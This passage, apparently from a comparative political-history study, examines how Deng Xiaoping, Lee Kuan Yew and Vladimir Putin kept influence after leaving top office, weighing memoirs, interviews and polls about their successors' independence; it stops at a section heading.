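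After Deng left the state commission as well, in the spring of 1990, he held no office that could explain his influence. Jiang remained in his post, but this is weak evidence of Deng's protection, since the two men may have agreed about most things. Graeme Smith, in the Lowy Institute's *Tiananmen’s “core” secret in the weeks that followed*, writes that Deng continued to rule from behind the throne. In party language the "core" is a leader whose colleagues accept his authority over them, and Smith calls Jiang core "in name only". Nathan, in his introduction to *The Last Secret*, says that Jiang could never claim the title. Both consider Jiang weak, though they disagree about whether he held the title.

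Deng's control over economic policy seems to have been less complete. Nathan writes that conservatives kept the upper hand for three years after the crackdown. Deng may have accepted some of this, because the austerity programme of 1989 was a response to inflation that his own price reform had worsened. Early in 1992, aged 87, he travelled through southern China and publicly pressed for faster reform. Nathan says that he did this to force the party to resume his programme, and that it worked. The party congress of October 1992 made a "socialist market economy" the party's official goal. At the same congress, the Yang brothers lost their military posts and Hu Jintao, then 49, joined the Standing Committee as Jiang's likely successor, a promotion that historians generally credit to Deng.

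The tour is the best single test of Deng's power without a post, and he passed it. But his method suggests that his power had shrunk. In 1987 and 1989 he had called the leaders to his house and told them what would happen. In 1992 he had to bypass them and appeal to a wider audience. Part of that audience already agreed with him, since the Central Committee had warned growth-minded provincial leaders in November 1989 to stop seeking exemptions from austerity. Jiang had been trying to keep a balance between Deng and the conservatives, so Deng may have prevailed more by making his side the safer one for Jiang than by overruling him.

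### The other veterans

Historians who see limits to Deng's power usually begin with Chen Yun and the other old revolutionaries, most of whom were more conservative than Deng about the economy. Their influence was strongest over appointments. Zhao told an interviewer that as general secretary he could scold the head of the propaganda department but could not replace him, because the man had other backers. He said posts at that level were settled once Deng and Chen agreed. If that is right, Chen could obstruct Deng's choices of officials to carry out his policies.

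Fewsmith describes other occasions when Deng did not get what he wanted. In 1987 Deng supported a Politburo seat for Deng Liqun, a conservative ideologist unrelated to him. That year's party congress was the first with more candidates than Central Committee seats, and the delegates voted Deng Liqun out before he could be considered for the Politburo. Deng also intended Zhao to keep directing the economy as general secretary, but when inflation rose in 1988, Li Peng and Yao Yilin concentrated economic decisions in the cabinet and left Zhao little control over them.

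Deng did better in direct confrontations. In 1987 he took propaganda work away from Deng Liqun, and Chen Yun and Li Xiannian, a former state president, could not openly oppose the decision, although they vouched for Deng Liqun. Several veterans wrote to Deng in 1988 to demand Zhao's dismissal, but he kept Zhao. Fewsmith finds no obvious case in Zhao's memoir of Deng giving way to the others against his own preference. The memoir is one participant's view, and Zhao admitted that he had few sources of information in Beijing and never learned much of what went on behind the scenes.

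In the speeches of June 1989, one veteran after another resisted Deng more subtly, by praising him and then condemning Zhao for policies that were really Deng's. Li Xiannian attacked the promotion of private business. Marshal Nie Rongzhen complained that the country had neglected its army, which was Deng's responsibility and not part of Zhao's job. The veterans could slow Deng's programme and fill offices with its opponents, but they could criticise it only by pretending it was someone else's.

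### Jiang and Hu leave the same offices

When Jiang Zemin retired as general secretary in 2002, he kept the party's military chair, as Deng had done in 1987. For the 22 months until September 2004, the new general secretary, Hu Jintao, was therefore Jiang's deputy on the military commission, as Zhao had been Deng's. Hu Jintao kept his post and eventually received the chair, in what Smith calls China's first peaceful transfer of power.

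Hu made a cleaner break than Jiang. In November 2012 he handed Xi Jinping the party leadership and the party's military chair together, and his state posts followed in March 2013, when the legislature met. Xi therefore never had to lead the party while his predecessor commanded the army. The handover alone does not establish why Hu left this way. He may have wanted Xi to have a free hand, or he may have lacked the support to stay.

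In 2012 some analysts wondered whether factions loyal to Jiang and Hu would dominate Xi. Five years later ChinaFile judged that those days seemed largely past, though rumours of Jiang's influence behind the scenes had persisted. Rumours are much weaker evidence than a recorded meeting at which a retired leader overrules the general secretary, and it is hard to name a decision Jiang settled after 2002 that was as large as those of 1989 or 1992. Holding a post cannot explain the difference between the two men, because Jiang had a major one for almost two years and Deng had none in 1992. Deng had led the generation that fought the revolution, and in 1992 many senior officials still owed their careers to him.

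### What outsiders knew, and when

Foreign observers identified Deng as the real leader long before they could describe how he led. Nathan's review of 1988 calls him the only person who could settle controversies among the leaders. When the Central Committee dismissed Zhao, NZPA-Reuter's *Shanghai party leader gets Zhao's job* reported that the meeting left little doubt that supreme power still lay with Deng. In November 1989 the Los Angeles Times reported a widespread belief that he would remain the ultimate arbiter while his health held. These judgements were sound, but they rested on his reputation and on guesses based on results. An observer in early 1989 could not have said whether Deng ruled by habit, by force of personality or by agreement.

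Zhao's remark to Gorbachev revealed the agreement but made it sound more formal than it was. His memoir, published in 2009, gave a participant's account of the gathering of 17 May. The text of the 1987 request, available by 2017, records applause, not the decision Zhao had described. It also confirms that Deng had the right to convene meetings, which Zhao had kept from Gorbachev.

*The Last Secret* extends the story past Zhao's fall, though its papers should be read with some caution. An intermediary passed them to the publisher on behalf of an unnamed official, at least five documents are missing, and the set includes nothing from Qiao Shi or Yao Yilin. The publisher compared four of the documents with versions the party later issued and found them consistent. One of the four is the speech in which Jiang promised to keep consulting Deng. He made that promise about ten weeks before the date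 on Deng's letter of resignation, and the party itself printed it in Jiang's selected works in 2006.

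## Lee Kuan Yew: a seat kept in the cabinet

Deng Xiaoping's colleagues did not publish their agreement to keep consulting him, whereas Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore since 1959, said publicly that he would stay involved. In his August 1988 National Day Rally speech, the most important speech a Singaporean prime minister makes each year, he said that anyone who expected him to retire for good after leaving the premiership should have their head examined. He also said that if he felt something was going wrong, even as people lowered him into his grave, "I will get up". According to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore says final farewell to its founding father Lee Kuan Yew*, people often joked about this remark as evidence that he found it hard to let go.

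Lee handed the premiership to Goh Chok Tong on 28 November 1990 and kept a seat in the cabinet until May 2011. He had said beforehand that he would not give up power completely, so it is unclear that he deceived anyone, even if he kept making major decisions after 1990.

### What each post allowed

| Post | Years | Power it carried | What it gave Lee in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | 1959–1990 | Chose ministers, led the cabinet, called elections | The last word on most large questions |
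| Secretary-general of the People's Action Party (PAP) | 1954–1992, with a short break in 1957 | Led the committee that picks candidates and can expel members | Two years as his successor's party leader |
| Chairman of GIC | 1981–2011 | Led the board of the company that invests Singapore's foreign reserves | Contacts in world finance and a close view of the reserves |
| Senior Minister | 1990–2004 | One voice in the cabinet, with no ministry and no veto | A hearing on any subject he chose |
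| Minister Mentor | 2004–2011 | The same | The same, in a cabinet led by his son |

Under Singapore's constitution, the president appoints and removes ministers on the prime minister's advice. Goh could therefore have ended Lee's time as Senior Minister whenever he liked, at least legally. Lee's old colleague S. Rajaratnam had held the title before him, from 1985 to 1988. According to VietNamNet, Lee's son, Lee Hsien Loong, created the advisory post of Minister Mentor when he became prime minister in 2004.

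Lee's strongest formal position after 1990 was the leadership of the PAP, which has governed Singapore since 1959. Members of parliament lose their seats if the party for which they stood expels them, and the prime minister must be a member of parliament. So for two years Lee led the committee that could in principle have removed Goh from office. There is no sign that he threatened to use this power. Deng's first two years of retirement were similar, although he commanded an army, which is much harder to defy than a party committee.

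Chairing GIC gave Lee no authority over the cabinet, but it kept him at the head of a very large state institution for more than twenty years after he stepped down as prime minister.

### A successor who was not his first choice

Goh was an economist who had run the state shipping line. The younger ministers chose him as their leader in the mid-1980s, although Lee had preferred Tony Tan, another minister of that generation. At the 1988 rally, Lee told the public that Goh was not his first choice and spent too much time trying to please everyone. A week later he told students that Goh seemed "wooden" before large audiences and might need a psychiatrist. Goh, who sat in the front row at the rally, was stunned, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Three Lees is too much’*, an interview about his authorised biography.

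Goh received a third rebuke in private. In 1988, while Lee was abroad and Goh was acting prime minister, Lee thought Goh was too slow to act against activists whom the government called Marxist conspirators. At a later cabinet meeting, Lee told Goh that he would have replaced him with Lee Hsien Loong at once if Lee Hsien Loong had not been Lee's son. Ahmad Mattar, then the environment minister, described the scene for the biography.

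Goh's position in the party's younger generation fits either view of what happened after 1990. If Lee could not get the man he wanted, Goh owed the job partly to his colleagues and had some support of his own. Soon after the rally, Goh told an audience that the second generation had decided on its leader "and that's that". But Lee spoke as if the premiership were still his to give, and a successor he had publicly belittled would find it harder to win a quarrel with him. Lee made the remark about his son two years before the handover, so it is better evidence of his power as prime minister than of his power afterwards.

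Lee also controlled when he left. He had said he would retire in September 1988, when he turned 65, and Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that August that he had reaffirmed the plan. Instead he asked Goh for two more years, and Goh, who did not feel ready, agreed. In early 1990 Lee told Goh to pick a date, adding that he thought he himself should stay in the cabinet. In the biography extracts in the South China Morning Post's *On Lee Kuan Yew’s Sentosa nudist colony idea, being a ‘seat warmer’*, Goh says that Lee was probably not fully confident in him and wanted "to guide and help; not to direct and control".

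### Goh's case that he made the decisions

Goh began his weekly cabinet meetings with what he called a "pre-cab" session, at which ministers argued freely without Lee. Lee then joined them for the meeting that settled policy. Goh ran it and made the final decision. Lee gave his views only occasionally, and when he did, he told stories from his experience. This account comes from *The Banyan and the Tembusu* (2009), a book chapter for which Goh and both Lees gave interviews. In Goh's first years, Lee made few speeches on domestic matters and stayed away from neighbouring countries so that Goh could build his own ties with their leaders.

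Lee took care to defer to Goh in public. He arrived at events before Goh, as protocol required, and refused when Goh asked him not to bother at informal ones. In his eulogy at Lee's state funeral, Goh recalled Lee explaining that people might otherwise think he did not respect Goh and "take their cue from there" (Goh, 2015, *Eulogy by ESM Goh Chok Tong*). These courtesies are weak evidence of who held power, because a patron who wanted to hide his control would have behaved the same way. Decisions on which the two men disagreed are better evidence.

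The clearest of these came in December 1992. Goh and the three colleagues who shared his four-member constituency resigned their seats to force a by-election. He hoped to beat the opposition politician J. B. Jeyaretnam, who was no longer banned from standing, and to win a mandate of his own. Goh would have lost the premiership if defeated. Lee repeatedly asked him whether he was sure he would win, but Goh went ahead. Jeyaretnam could not field a full team, and Goh's side beat another party with 72.9 per cent of the vote.

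Goh understood the risk, Lee cared deeply about the succession, and Goh got his way. This is close to the kind of disagreement that shows whether a former leader has influence or control, but Lee's response makes the case less clear. Once he saw that he could not change Goh's mind, he promised that if Goh lost, the party would call another by-election elsewhere to get him back into parliament. He was supporting Goh, but he also sounded sure that the party would do as he said.

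In 1996 Goh ordered an inquiry into Lee's purchase of a luxury flat at a discount from a developer who was a friend. He could have settled the matter quietly, since the discount was not unusually large and nothing hinted at corruption. Goh later said that a prime minister who feared Lee would "hammer" him for it did not deserve the job. The inquiry cleared everyone, which was useful to Lee and tested Goh's independence less than an adverse finding would have. Still, few retired rulers have had to answer questions from a government led by their own protégé.

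Whom officials call in a crisis can also show who holds power. In March 1991, four months after the handover, hijackers seized a Singapore Airlines plane. A senior civil servant rang Goh just before 11 p.m., and Goh told him to carry on and went to bed. *4G leader will have to bring rest of team together* (Lai, 2021) presents this as a sign of Goh's trust in his deputies. The call also shows that the crisis team thought it had to inform Goh, but the account does not establish whether anyone rang Lee as well.

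Goh had also recruited many of the people around him. In a speech praising Goh's second volume, Lee Hsien Loong listed sixteen politicians, himself included, whom Goh had persuaded to enter politics (Lee, 2021, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the launch*). The list includes several future deputy prime ministers and two future presidents. Many cabinet ministers therefore owed their careers at least partly to Goh. But some of them joined while Lee Kuan Yew was still prime minister and could not have become ministers without his approval.

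Goh adds that it was better to have Lee in the cabinet than outside it, because members are bound by collective decisions. A minister who loses an argument in cabinet has to defend the result in public or resign. Deng had no such duty in 1992, when he toured southern China and appealed over the heads of the party's leaders. By this argument, Lee's seat gave him influence but also limited him.

Almost all of this comes from Goh, who had good reason to want to be seen as more than a stand-in. He gave most of his account after Lee died and could not contradict him. The by-election and the inquiry are better established than his descriptions of cabinet meetings, because the public saw both at the time.

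### The case that Lee still ruled

Lee compared the handover to flying a plane. From 1988 to 1990, he said, Goh was already flying it, but "I was the master control. I could take over at any time." After 1990 Goh sat in front and Lee behind. By his own account, Lee kept supervising Goh for two or three more years, then left him alone apart from telling him now and then to watch a particular meter. He gave up the party leadership at about the time he says this supervision ended.

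Scholars have been less willing to accept that he stopped. Diane Mauzy and R. S. Milne's *Singapore Politics under the People's Action Party* (2002) describes Lee's new post as a way to follow his successors' major decisions and intervene when he thought it necessary. Ross Worthington's *Governance in Singapore* (2003) examines the small circle of ministers and senior officials at the centre of government and their links to state agencies and state-owned companies. Michael Barr's *The Ruling Elite of Singapore* (2014) goes furthest, arguing that Lee deliberately built the country's networks of power to strengthen himself and his family, and that the sovereign wealth funds were among their main institutions. If Barr is right, Lee's chairmanship of GIC mattered more than its legal powers suggest.

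Lee's networks show that he could get things done without giving orders, but not that he would have won a dispute with the prime minister. Close ties among a few senior people are also to be expected in a small country that one party has governed for decades.

In *Singapore: The Air-Conditioned Nation* (2000), the journalist and later academic Cherian George calls Lee the country's most influential leader even after the handover, and often the cabinet's boldest thinker. He sees Lee's influence in the firm line taken with Malaysia and credits him with starting the overhaul of the financial sector after 1997, which Lee Hsien Loong carried out. He writes that people knew the government was serious when Lee Kuan Yew put his moral authority behind a policy.

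Lee also intervened openly. In January 1994, in his first major parliamentary speech as Senior Minister, he argued that the government should raise ministers' salaries and tie them to the pay of top professionals. The government adopted the policy. In 2004 he stepped into a dispute between Singapore Airlines and its union, and *The Banyan and the Tembusu* remarks that he "seemed to just charge in". Goh replied that Lee cleared every such move with him and was the best man for this one because he had handled a similar dispute as prime minister.

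In each of these cases Lee got what he wanted, but Goh seems to have wanted it too, and Goh still defended high ministerial pay decades later. The cases are evidence that Lee had ideas and the standing to promote them, but they cannot show what would have happened if Goh had said no. Nobody has yet documented a major decision after 1990 that Goh wanted and Lee blocked.

Carl Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions would explain why there might be no record of Lee vetoing anything. In 1992 Goh, the prime minister, asked Tommy Koh, a prominent diplomat, to chair a review of censorship. Before starting work, Koh went to Lee, told him he was going to propose liberalisation and asked for his support. Lee gave it, saying that it was important for the prime minister "to be seen to be his own man". Goh had already appointed Koh, yet Koh still felt he needed Lee's blessing. If Lee had objected,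 Koh might well have proposed something milder, and there would have been no veto to record.

Goh said he stayed away from the airport during the hijacking because the people in charge would not have dared to decide anything without asking him. He had run the risk that ministers would defer to Lee in the same way in every cabinet meeting Lee attended. The pre-cab sessions look like an attempt to deal with this risk, since ministers could at least form a view before Lee arrived.

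Lee did lose some arguments. He thought Goh's consultative style wasted time, but Goh kept it. When tourism was weak, Lee suggested a nudist colony on Sentosa or another offshore island, and the younger ministers vetoed it. The dispute over style matters more than the minor one over the colony because it concerned how Goh would govern for fourteen years.

### Father and son

Lee Hsien Loong was deputy prime minister throughout Goh's premiership and succeeded him in August 2004. Many Singaporeans had therefore seen Goh as a seat-warmer. Goh says that Lee always believed his son had the qualities to be prime minister but knew that a direct succession would look dynastic. Two of Lee's oldest colleagues, Toh Chin Chye and Ong Pang Boon, had openly opposed a direct succession. Goh's premiership between the two Lees solved that problem, whether or not anyone planned it.

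Goh insists that he recruited Lee Hsien Loong himself, and he showed his biographer the file, which includes a CV and records of two rounds of interviews. He also says that as prime minister he chose Lee Hsien Loong over Ong Teng Cheong as his deputy because he wanted someone younger than himself. But he says that if he had not suggested Lee Hsien Loong before the 1984 election, Lee Kuan Yew might have concluded that he was afraid of competition, so he was at least aware of how he would be judged for leaving out Lee Kuan Yew's son.

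The length of Goh's term counts against the seat-warmer theory, although Lee Hsien Loong's cancer in 1992 may have delayed any plan for him to take over sooner. Goh says he chose when to leave. Soon after the 2001 election he told Lee Kuan Yew that he meant to step down, and Lee replied that there was no hurry, though only the two of them could confirm that conversation. Lee's hopes for his son were well known, but his son could have succeeded Goh because he was able and well placed, without Lee running the government in the meantime.

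After 2004 Lee's son was prime minister, which probably gave Lee easier access than any title could. But father and son had already clashed in cabinet under Goh, who said the younger Lee was no "yes-man". In January 2011, in the interview book *Hard Truths to Keep Singapore Going*, Lee Kuan Yew urged Singapore's Muslims to be less strict in religious observance so that they would integrate better. His son said publicly that he held a different view, and in March the father said he stood corrected. Singaporeans had rarely seen a prime minister contradict Lee and Lee back down.

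### The election of 2011 and after

The PAP easily won a majority of seats in the general election of 7 May 2011 but had its worst result in 46 years, according to PRI's *Singapore's founding father resigns after "watershed" election* (2011). The opposition took a record number of seats. A week later Lee, then 87, and Goh, who had been Senior Minister since 2004, announced that they would leave the cabinet. In their *Joint Statement by SM Goh Chok Tong and MM Lee Kuan Yew* (2011), they wrote that the prime minister and his younger team should have a "fresh clean slate". The prime minister did not accept at once and told reporters that he wanted a few days to think (Ibrahim, 2011). Lee attended his last cabinet meeting on 19 May.

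The law scholar Eugene Tan saw the resignations as part of the party's soul-searching. *A new, post-Lee Kuan Yew era* (Tan, 2011) quotes Lee Hsien Loong's remark that many voters wanted a different style of government. The party blamed its founder's presence for some of its lost votes, so it evidently thought that voters still saw him as part of the government. Voters could act on that impression because his role was public.

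Lee lost his place in the discussions where ministers settled policy. He also gave up the chair of GIC, which passed to his son. He stayed in parliament, had regular lunches with Goh until his health failed in 2013, and kept visiting his office until a few weeks before he died in March 2015. The government soon revised its policy on ministers' pay, which was closely linked to him. In January 2012 it accepted the advice of a committee it had appointed and cut the prime minister's salary by more than a third. The new formula still tied pay to the incomes of top earners, the principle Lee had defended in 1994. Public anger is enough to explain the cut, so the cut is only weak evidence that Lee's presence had protected the old salaries.

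### Senior Ministers since Lee

Goh's years as Senior Minister help to distinguish the power of the title from the personal influence of the man who held it. He stayed in the cabinet in 2004 because Lee Hsien Loong asked him to, and he also chaired the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank. In April 2005, when parliament debated whether to allow casinos, he said that he personally neither approved of gambling nor opposed it (Goh, 2005, *Speech by Senior Minister Goh Chok Tong in Parliament*).

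Nobody seriously claimed that Goh was running the government. The number of foreigners receiving permanent residence rose to nearly 80,000 in 2008, while he was in the cabinet, and he later said he was "surprised and annoyed" to learn of it. By 2018 he held only the honorary title of Emeritus Senior Minister. When he publicly called for clarity about who would succeed Lee Hsien Loong, the prime minister and his younger colleagues answered, rather testily, that they would decide at their own pace. A cabinet seat evidently let a former prime minister give his views, but whether anyone had to heed them depended on who he was.

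Lee Hsien Loong did the same in May 2024. He handed the premiership to Lawrence Wong, whom the younger ministers had chosen as their leader, and became Senior Minister. He passed on the party leadership seven months later, in December, whereas his father had taken two years. He remained chairman of GIC after the handover.

He was still Senior Minister when Wong announced a new cabinet on 22 July 2026. Wong also gave the title to K. Shanmugam, who remained minister for home affairs. Devaraj (2026), in *Shanmugam appointed Senior Minister, continues in his national security, home affairs roles*, notes that Shanmugam is the first person to hold the title without having been prime minister or deputy prime minister. Wong said that he valued both men's counsel and that they would increasingly mentor younger office-holders. The title is now less closely tied to former prime ministers, and a Senior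 Minister need not be about to leave office.

Wong has at least some of the powers that Goh lacked at first. He leads the party and has kept the finance ministry, and in the same reshuffle he promoted first-term politicians over more experienced colleagues. CNA's *New Cabinet line-up bears PM Wong's stamp* (2026) describes the line-up as his own work and a team he can trust. But Lee Hsien Loong may well have helped to train or pick many of its members, and no public disagreement between the two men has yet shown who would prevail.

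### Can declared influence be a sham?

If Lee had been able to overrule Goh on anything he cared about, and had said so, Singapore would have had open joint rule with confusing titles, not a sham handover. Critics could still have objected that voters had elected one leader and got two, but not that Lee had deceived the voters.

Declarations of retained power are rarely complete. Lee openly kept a cabinet seat, and in 1988 he said he intended to intervene in an emergency. Outsiders could not learn from this how often he intervened, or whether Goh could refuse him. Cabinet discussions were confidential, so Singaporeans had to take the ministers' word that Goh decided. Lee recalled telling him, "You are the boss; you decide." If Goh could not have refused him, that account would be false and the arrangement would be a sham, even though everyone knew Lee was still in the cabinet.

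On the evidence so far, the arrangement was not a sham for most of Goh's premiership. Goh defied Lee over the by-election and investigated him over the flat, and both men cared about the outcome. The evidence is weaker for the first two years, when Lee led the party and, by his own account, was still monitoring Goh closely. A cabinet record of Lee overruling Goh after 1992 would change this judgement.

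Disclosing a former leader's power can also strengthen it. After 1988 every minister and civil servant in Singapore had heard that Lee would rise from his grave if he disliked what he saw. He did not need to remind them, and some, like Koh, went to ask him first. A secret arrangement such as Deng's can influence only the people who know about it.

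## Putin and Medvedev: a placeholder and a return to office

Like Lee Kuan Yew, Vladimir Putin openly stayed in government. When he left the Russian presidency in May 2008, he became prime minister and leader of the ruling party, United Russia. For more than three years, Russians could not find out whether the new president, Dmitry Medvedev, was free to seek a second term or had already agreed to keep the post for Putin. On 24 September 2011 the two men announced that Putin would return to the presidency, and they said they had reached an understanding years earlier.

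### A limit on consecutive terms

Putin won the presidency in 2000 and 2004. The constitution barred him from a third consecutive term, so he could not run in March 2008, but he could run again later. His circle could have changed the constitution to let him stay. Rogoża (2011), in *In Putin's Shadow*, a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, argues that they followed the rule to keep a claim to democratic legitimacy while preserving their own positions and wealth. A new president could also improve Russia's image abroad.

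Medvedev was a lawyer who had worked under Putin in the St Petersburg mayor's office in the 1990s and later served as his chief of staff. Rogoża writes that Putin's circle valued his loyalty and his lack of any clear ambition to lead. Medvedev won 70.3 per cent of the vote in the first round and made Putin prime minister. Observers called the pair "the tandem".

### Powers on paper and in practice

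Legally, Medvedev was much more powerful than Putin and could dismiss him and the whole cabinet. But a new prime minister needed the consent of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, where United Russia held more than two-thirds of the seats. If the Duma refused three times, the president could appoint his choice anyway, but he then had to dissolve the Duma and call an election, and Medvedev had no party of his own to contest it.

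| Area | Legal power | What happened under Medvedev |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | The president could dismiss it | Medvedev often criticised ministers but dismissed none of those he criticised before September 2011 |
| Foreign policy | The president directed it | Medvedev negotiated with foreign leaders and signed a nuclear arms treaty with the United States |
| Regional governors | The president chose them, and regional legislatures confirmed them | Medvedev replaced or reappointed more than half; in his first year at least, his chief of staff checked the names with Putin |
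| Legislation | The president could veto it | Medvedev vetoed new limits on demonstrations in November 2010, then signed a nearly identical law |
| Economy | The prime minister managed it | Putin kept control, and foreign oil companies signed major deals in his presence |

Medvedev had less power in practice than in law, largely because of appointments. According to Rogoża, Putin filled the institutions around the new president with his own associates. Sergei Naryshkin took charge of Medvedev's administration, Alexander Bortnikov headed the Federal Security Service, and Nikolai Patrushev became secretary of the Security Council. The foreign and interior ministers, who answered to the president, kept the jobs they had held under Putin. Medvedev placed a few allies in minor posts in his administration, but they had also begun their state careers under Putin. Yuri Kovalchuk, a banker close to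 Putin, controlled several television channels.

Officials often ignored or diluted Medvedev's orders. In March 2011 he told ministers to leave the boards of state companies, and the departing officials tried to put their own associates in the vacant seats. He had also called for abolishing the state corporations, eight bodies that controlled huge public assets, but three years later only one had become an ordinary joint-stock company. After residents of Khimki, outside Moscow, protested against a motorway through their forest, he stopped the work, but it resumed some months later with minimal changes to the plans.

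Officials sometimes frustrate strong presidents too, but Medvedev had fewer ways than Putin to punish disobedience. As president, Putin had chaired weekly cabinet meetings at which he often blamed ministers in public, a practice that Medvedev's government dropped. Officials also knew that Putin might soon be president again.

### From Georgia to Libya

The war with Georgia began in August 2008, three months after Medvedev took office. It lasted a few days, and Moscow then recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, South Ossetia and Abkhazia, as independent states. Medvedev used harsh anti-Western language, and his poll ratings soared, according to the Mail & Guardian's *From Putin's shadow* (2009). But Putin's circle would also have favoured this hard line, so the war is poor evidence that Medvedev was independent of Putin. The public seems to have agreed. The share of Russians who told the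 Levada Center, an independent pollster, that Medvedev held real power fell from 22 per cent in April 2008 to 12 per cent in February 2009.

That autumn Medvedev proposed longer terms in his first annual address to parliament. The resulting amendment extended the president's term from four years to six and the Duma's from four to five, starting with the next elections. It added to speculation that Putin would return, since two terms would now last twelve years. At the time it was weak evidence that he would, because Medvedev would have gained just as much by winning the next election himself. Putin won it instead and became the first president to serve a six-year term.

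On 10 September 2009 Medvedev published "Russia, Forward!" on the news site Gazeta.Ru. He attacked Russia's "primitive resource economy" and its corruption, and predicted that parties would one day form governments instead of governments forming parties. Many readers took this as criticism of Putin's system. Two months later he gave his second annual address, which The Moscow Times' *'A' for Rhetoric, 'D' for Action* (2009) criticized for offering only small measures, such as a common rule for the size of regional legislatures. The columnist argued that this was because most of the people around Medvedev had built the existing system and thought it worked well.

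United Russia then drew on both the article and "Putin's Plan" for its new party programme, The Moscow Times reported, so its leaders evidently did not see the article as a threat. Rogoża thinks Putin had approved of Medvedev's liberal language since the 2007 campaign because it helped to attract Western investment. In a Levada poll taken the month the article appeared, 67 per cent said Putin and his circle were the main influence on Medvedev's policies, and 20 per cent said Medvedev acted independently (reported in The Moscow Times). The article showed that Medvedev could openly hold different views from Putin, but not that he could carry them out.

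A more practical test came in September 2010, when Medvedev dismissed Yuri Luzhkov, who had been mayor of Moscow for almost twenty years. By October, 76 per cent of Russians approved of Medvedev and 77 per cent of Putin, and a Levada sociologist thought the dismissal might partly explain Medvedev's gain (The Moscow Times' *Medvedev's Popularity Hits 76%, Close to Putin's 77%* (2010)). In September, 29 per cent of Muscovites said they would vote for Putin as president and 17 per cent for Medvedev. By December, Medvedev led in the city by 27 to 16, though Putin still led nationwide by 31 to 21, according to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Overtakes Putin* (2011).

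Observers learned more from the choice of Luzhkov's replacement than from his dismissal. Baturo and Mikhaylov cite *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*'s sources, who believed that Putin and Medvedev could not agree on a candidate and that the choice would therefore show whether Medvedev was gaining ground. The new mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, was a close associate of Putin. Medvedev could remove one of the most powerful men in the country but could not replace him with an ally. If Putin also wanted Luzhkov gone, the dismissal was not a victory over Putin either.

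In March 2011 the United Nations Security Council authorised force in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's government was fighting a rebellion. Russia usually vetoed such resolutions, but it abstained on Medvedev's instructions, which allowed this one to pass. Several companies close to Putin's circle had business in Libya, including Gazprom and Russian Railways. Putin criticised the resolution in public, and Medvedev called his words "unacceptable".

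The abstention is the clearest known case of Medvedev prevailing over Putin on a major question. It is stronger evidence of limits on Putin's power if he tried to stop it. dekoder's *The President's Words*, part of an online project on the language of Russia's presidents, says that Putin had called for a veto. Rogoża mentions only his criticism of the resolution. If Putin spoke up only after the vote, he may have been distancing himself from a decision he had chosen not to fight. Medvedev also needed little help from officials, since he only had to instruct Russia's diplomats, whereas appointing a mayor or breaking up a state corporation required the cooperation of many people who owed their posts to Putin.

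### Who would stand in 2012

Both leaders repeatedly said that they would decide together, when the time came, which of them would run. The Moscow Times' *Medvedev 'Wants' 2nd Term* (2010) reported that Arkady Dvorkovich, Medvedev's economic adviser, believed the president wanted a second term and that nobody had yet decided. In April 2011 Medvedev told Chinese state television that he might run. He also admitted that he and Putin disagreed about how Russia should develop, according to OSW's *The Russian Federation* (2011). In June he told the Financial Times, in an answer reprinted by The World (2011), that any president "simply must want to run", but that whether he would run was another matter.

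Rogoża (2011), in *Liberalny „testament” prezydenta Miedwiediewa?*, a commentary of 9 March, interpreted one of Medvedev's speeches as a sign that he was giving up on a second term. She argued that he had spent months showing loyalty to the ruling elite in the hope of winning one, and that he was criticising the system again to protect his reputation as a moderniser now that Putin's return looked likelier.

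People who openly backed Medvedev suffered for it, and he did not protect them. Gleb Pavlovsky, a political consultant who had long worked for the Kremlin, called for Medvedev's re-election and criticised Putin. He lost his post as a presidential adviser and had to close his foundation. The banker Alexander Lebedev had to sell most of his assets under pressure from the security service, and Sergei Mironov lost the chair of the upper house of parliament. This might mean that Medvedev's candidacy was a real threat to Putin, but it would also make sense if the two men had already agreed on Putin's return and Medvedev's supporters were getting in the way.

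Two days after the party congress that settled who would run for president, the business daily *Vedomosti* published a reconstruction of the months before it. Its sources thought that Medvedev might have planned to announce his candidacy at a large press conference on 18 May 2011. Shortly before the press conference, Putin unexpectedly launched a new movement, the All-Russia People's Front, and Medvedev did not announce a candidacy. The sources believed that the two leaders agreed on Putin's candidacy in August. At the end of August, the political elite still did not know who the candidate would be. Krainova (2011) reported that on 1 September a source close to the Kremlin could say only that one of the leaders would probably reveal his plans at the congress later that month.

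### "Reached long ago"

At the congress on 24 September, Medvedev proposed that the party support Putin for president. Medvedev accepted first place on its list for the December parliamentary election and said he was ready to head the next government. According to TASS, the state news agency, he told delegates that the two men had discussed this scenario when they first formed their alliance, but had kept quiet for reasons of "political expediency". Putin went further and said they had reached an understanding "long ago, several years back".

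Medvedev claimed only that they had discussed this outcome, which could describe one of several plans, while Putin spoke of an understanding about what to do. Taken literally, Putin's version contradicts what both men had told the public since 2008, so either those earlier statements or his statement at the congress misled people. Colton and Hale (2013), in *Putin's Uneasy Return*, call the announcement arguably the tandem's biggest mistake. Russians compared the swap to castling in chess, and the claim of an old agreement made it look like a trick on voters.

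When Alexei Kudrin, the finance minister, heard the news, he declared that he would not serve in a cabinet under Medvedev, and Medvedev dismissed him. In January 2012 Kudrin contradicted Putin, telling Channel One, a state television channel, that he did not believe the two men had agreed on the swap four years earlier (Filatova, 2012, *Kudrin Says Job Swap Not Decided in 2007*). He told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the announcement had completely surprised him, and that Medvedev had stressed his wish for another term at practically every meeting and had not seemed to be pretending.

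Kudrin's evidence about Medvedev's wishes is fairly strong, because he had just fallen out with Medvedev, had little reason to flatter him, and was contradicting a public statement by the country's most powerful man. His evidence on whether an agreement existed is weaker, because he was not present at Putin and Medvedev's private talks. Medvedev could have made a promise in 2007 and later hoped Putin would release him from it.

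Other details support Kudrin. Dvorkovich, one of Medvedev's closest advisers, was publicly disappointed. A journalist at the congress recalled that someone had that day handwritten Medvedev's name in a blank space at the top of the party list. Colton and Hale report that the swap caught the party's campaign strategists unprepared. But a secret agreement between Putin and Medvedev would have surprised them all too, so these details cannot rule one out.

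In October Medvedev said that he and Putin had never competed and that he would not have become president without their twenty-year alliance (Vesnovskaya, in *Russia*). This may have been true, or he may have said it to keep his dignity after losing.

### Placeholder, joint ruler or failed successor

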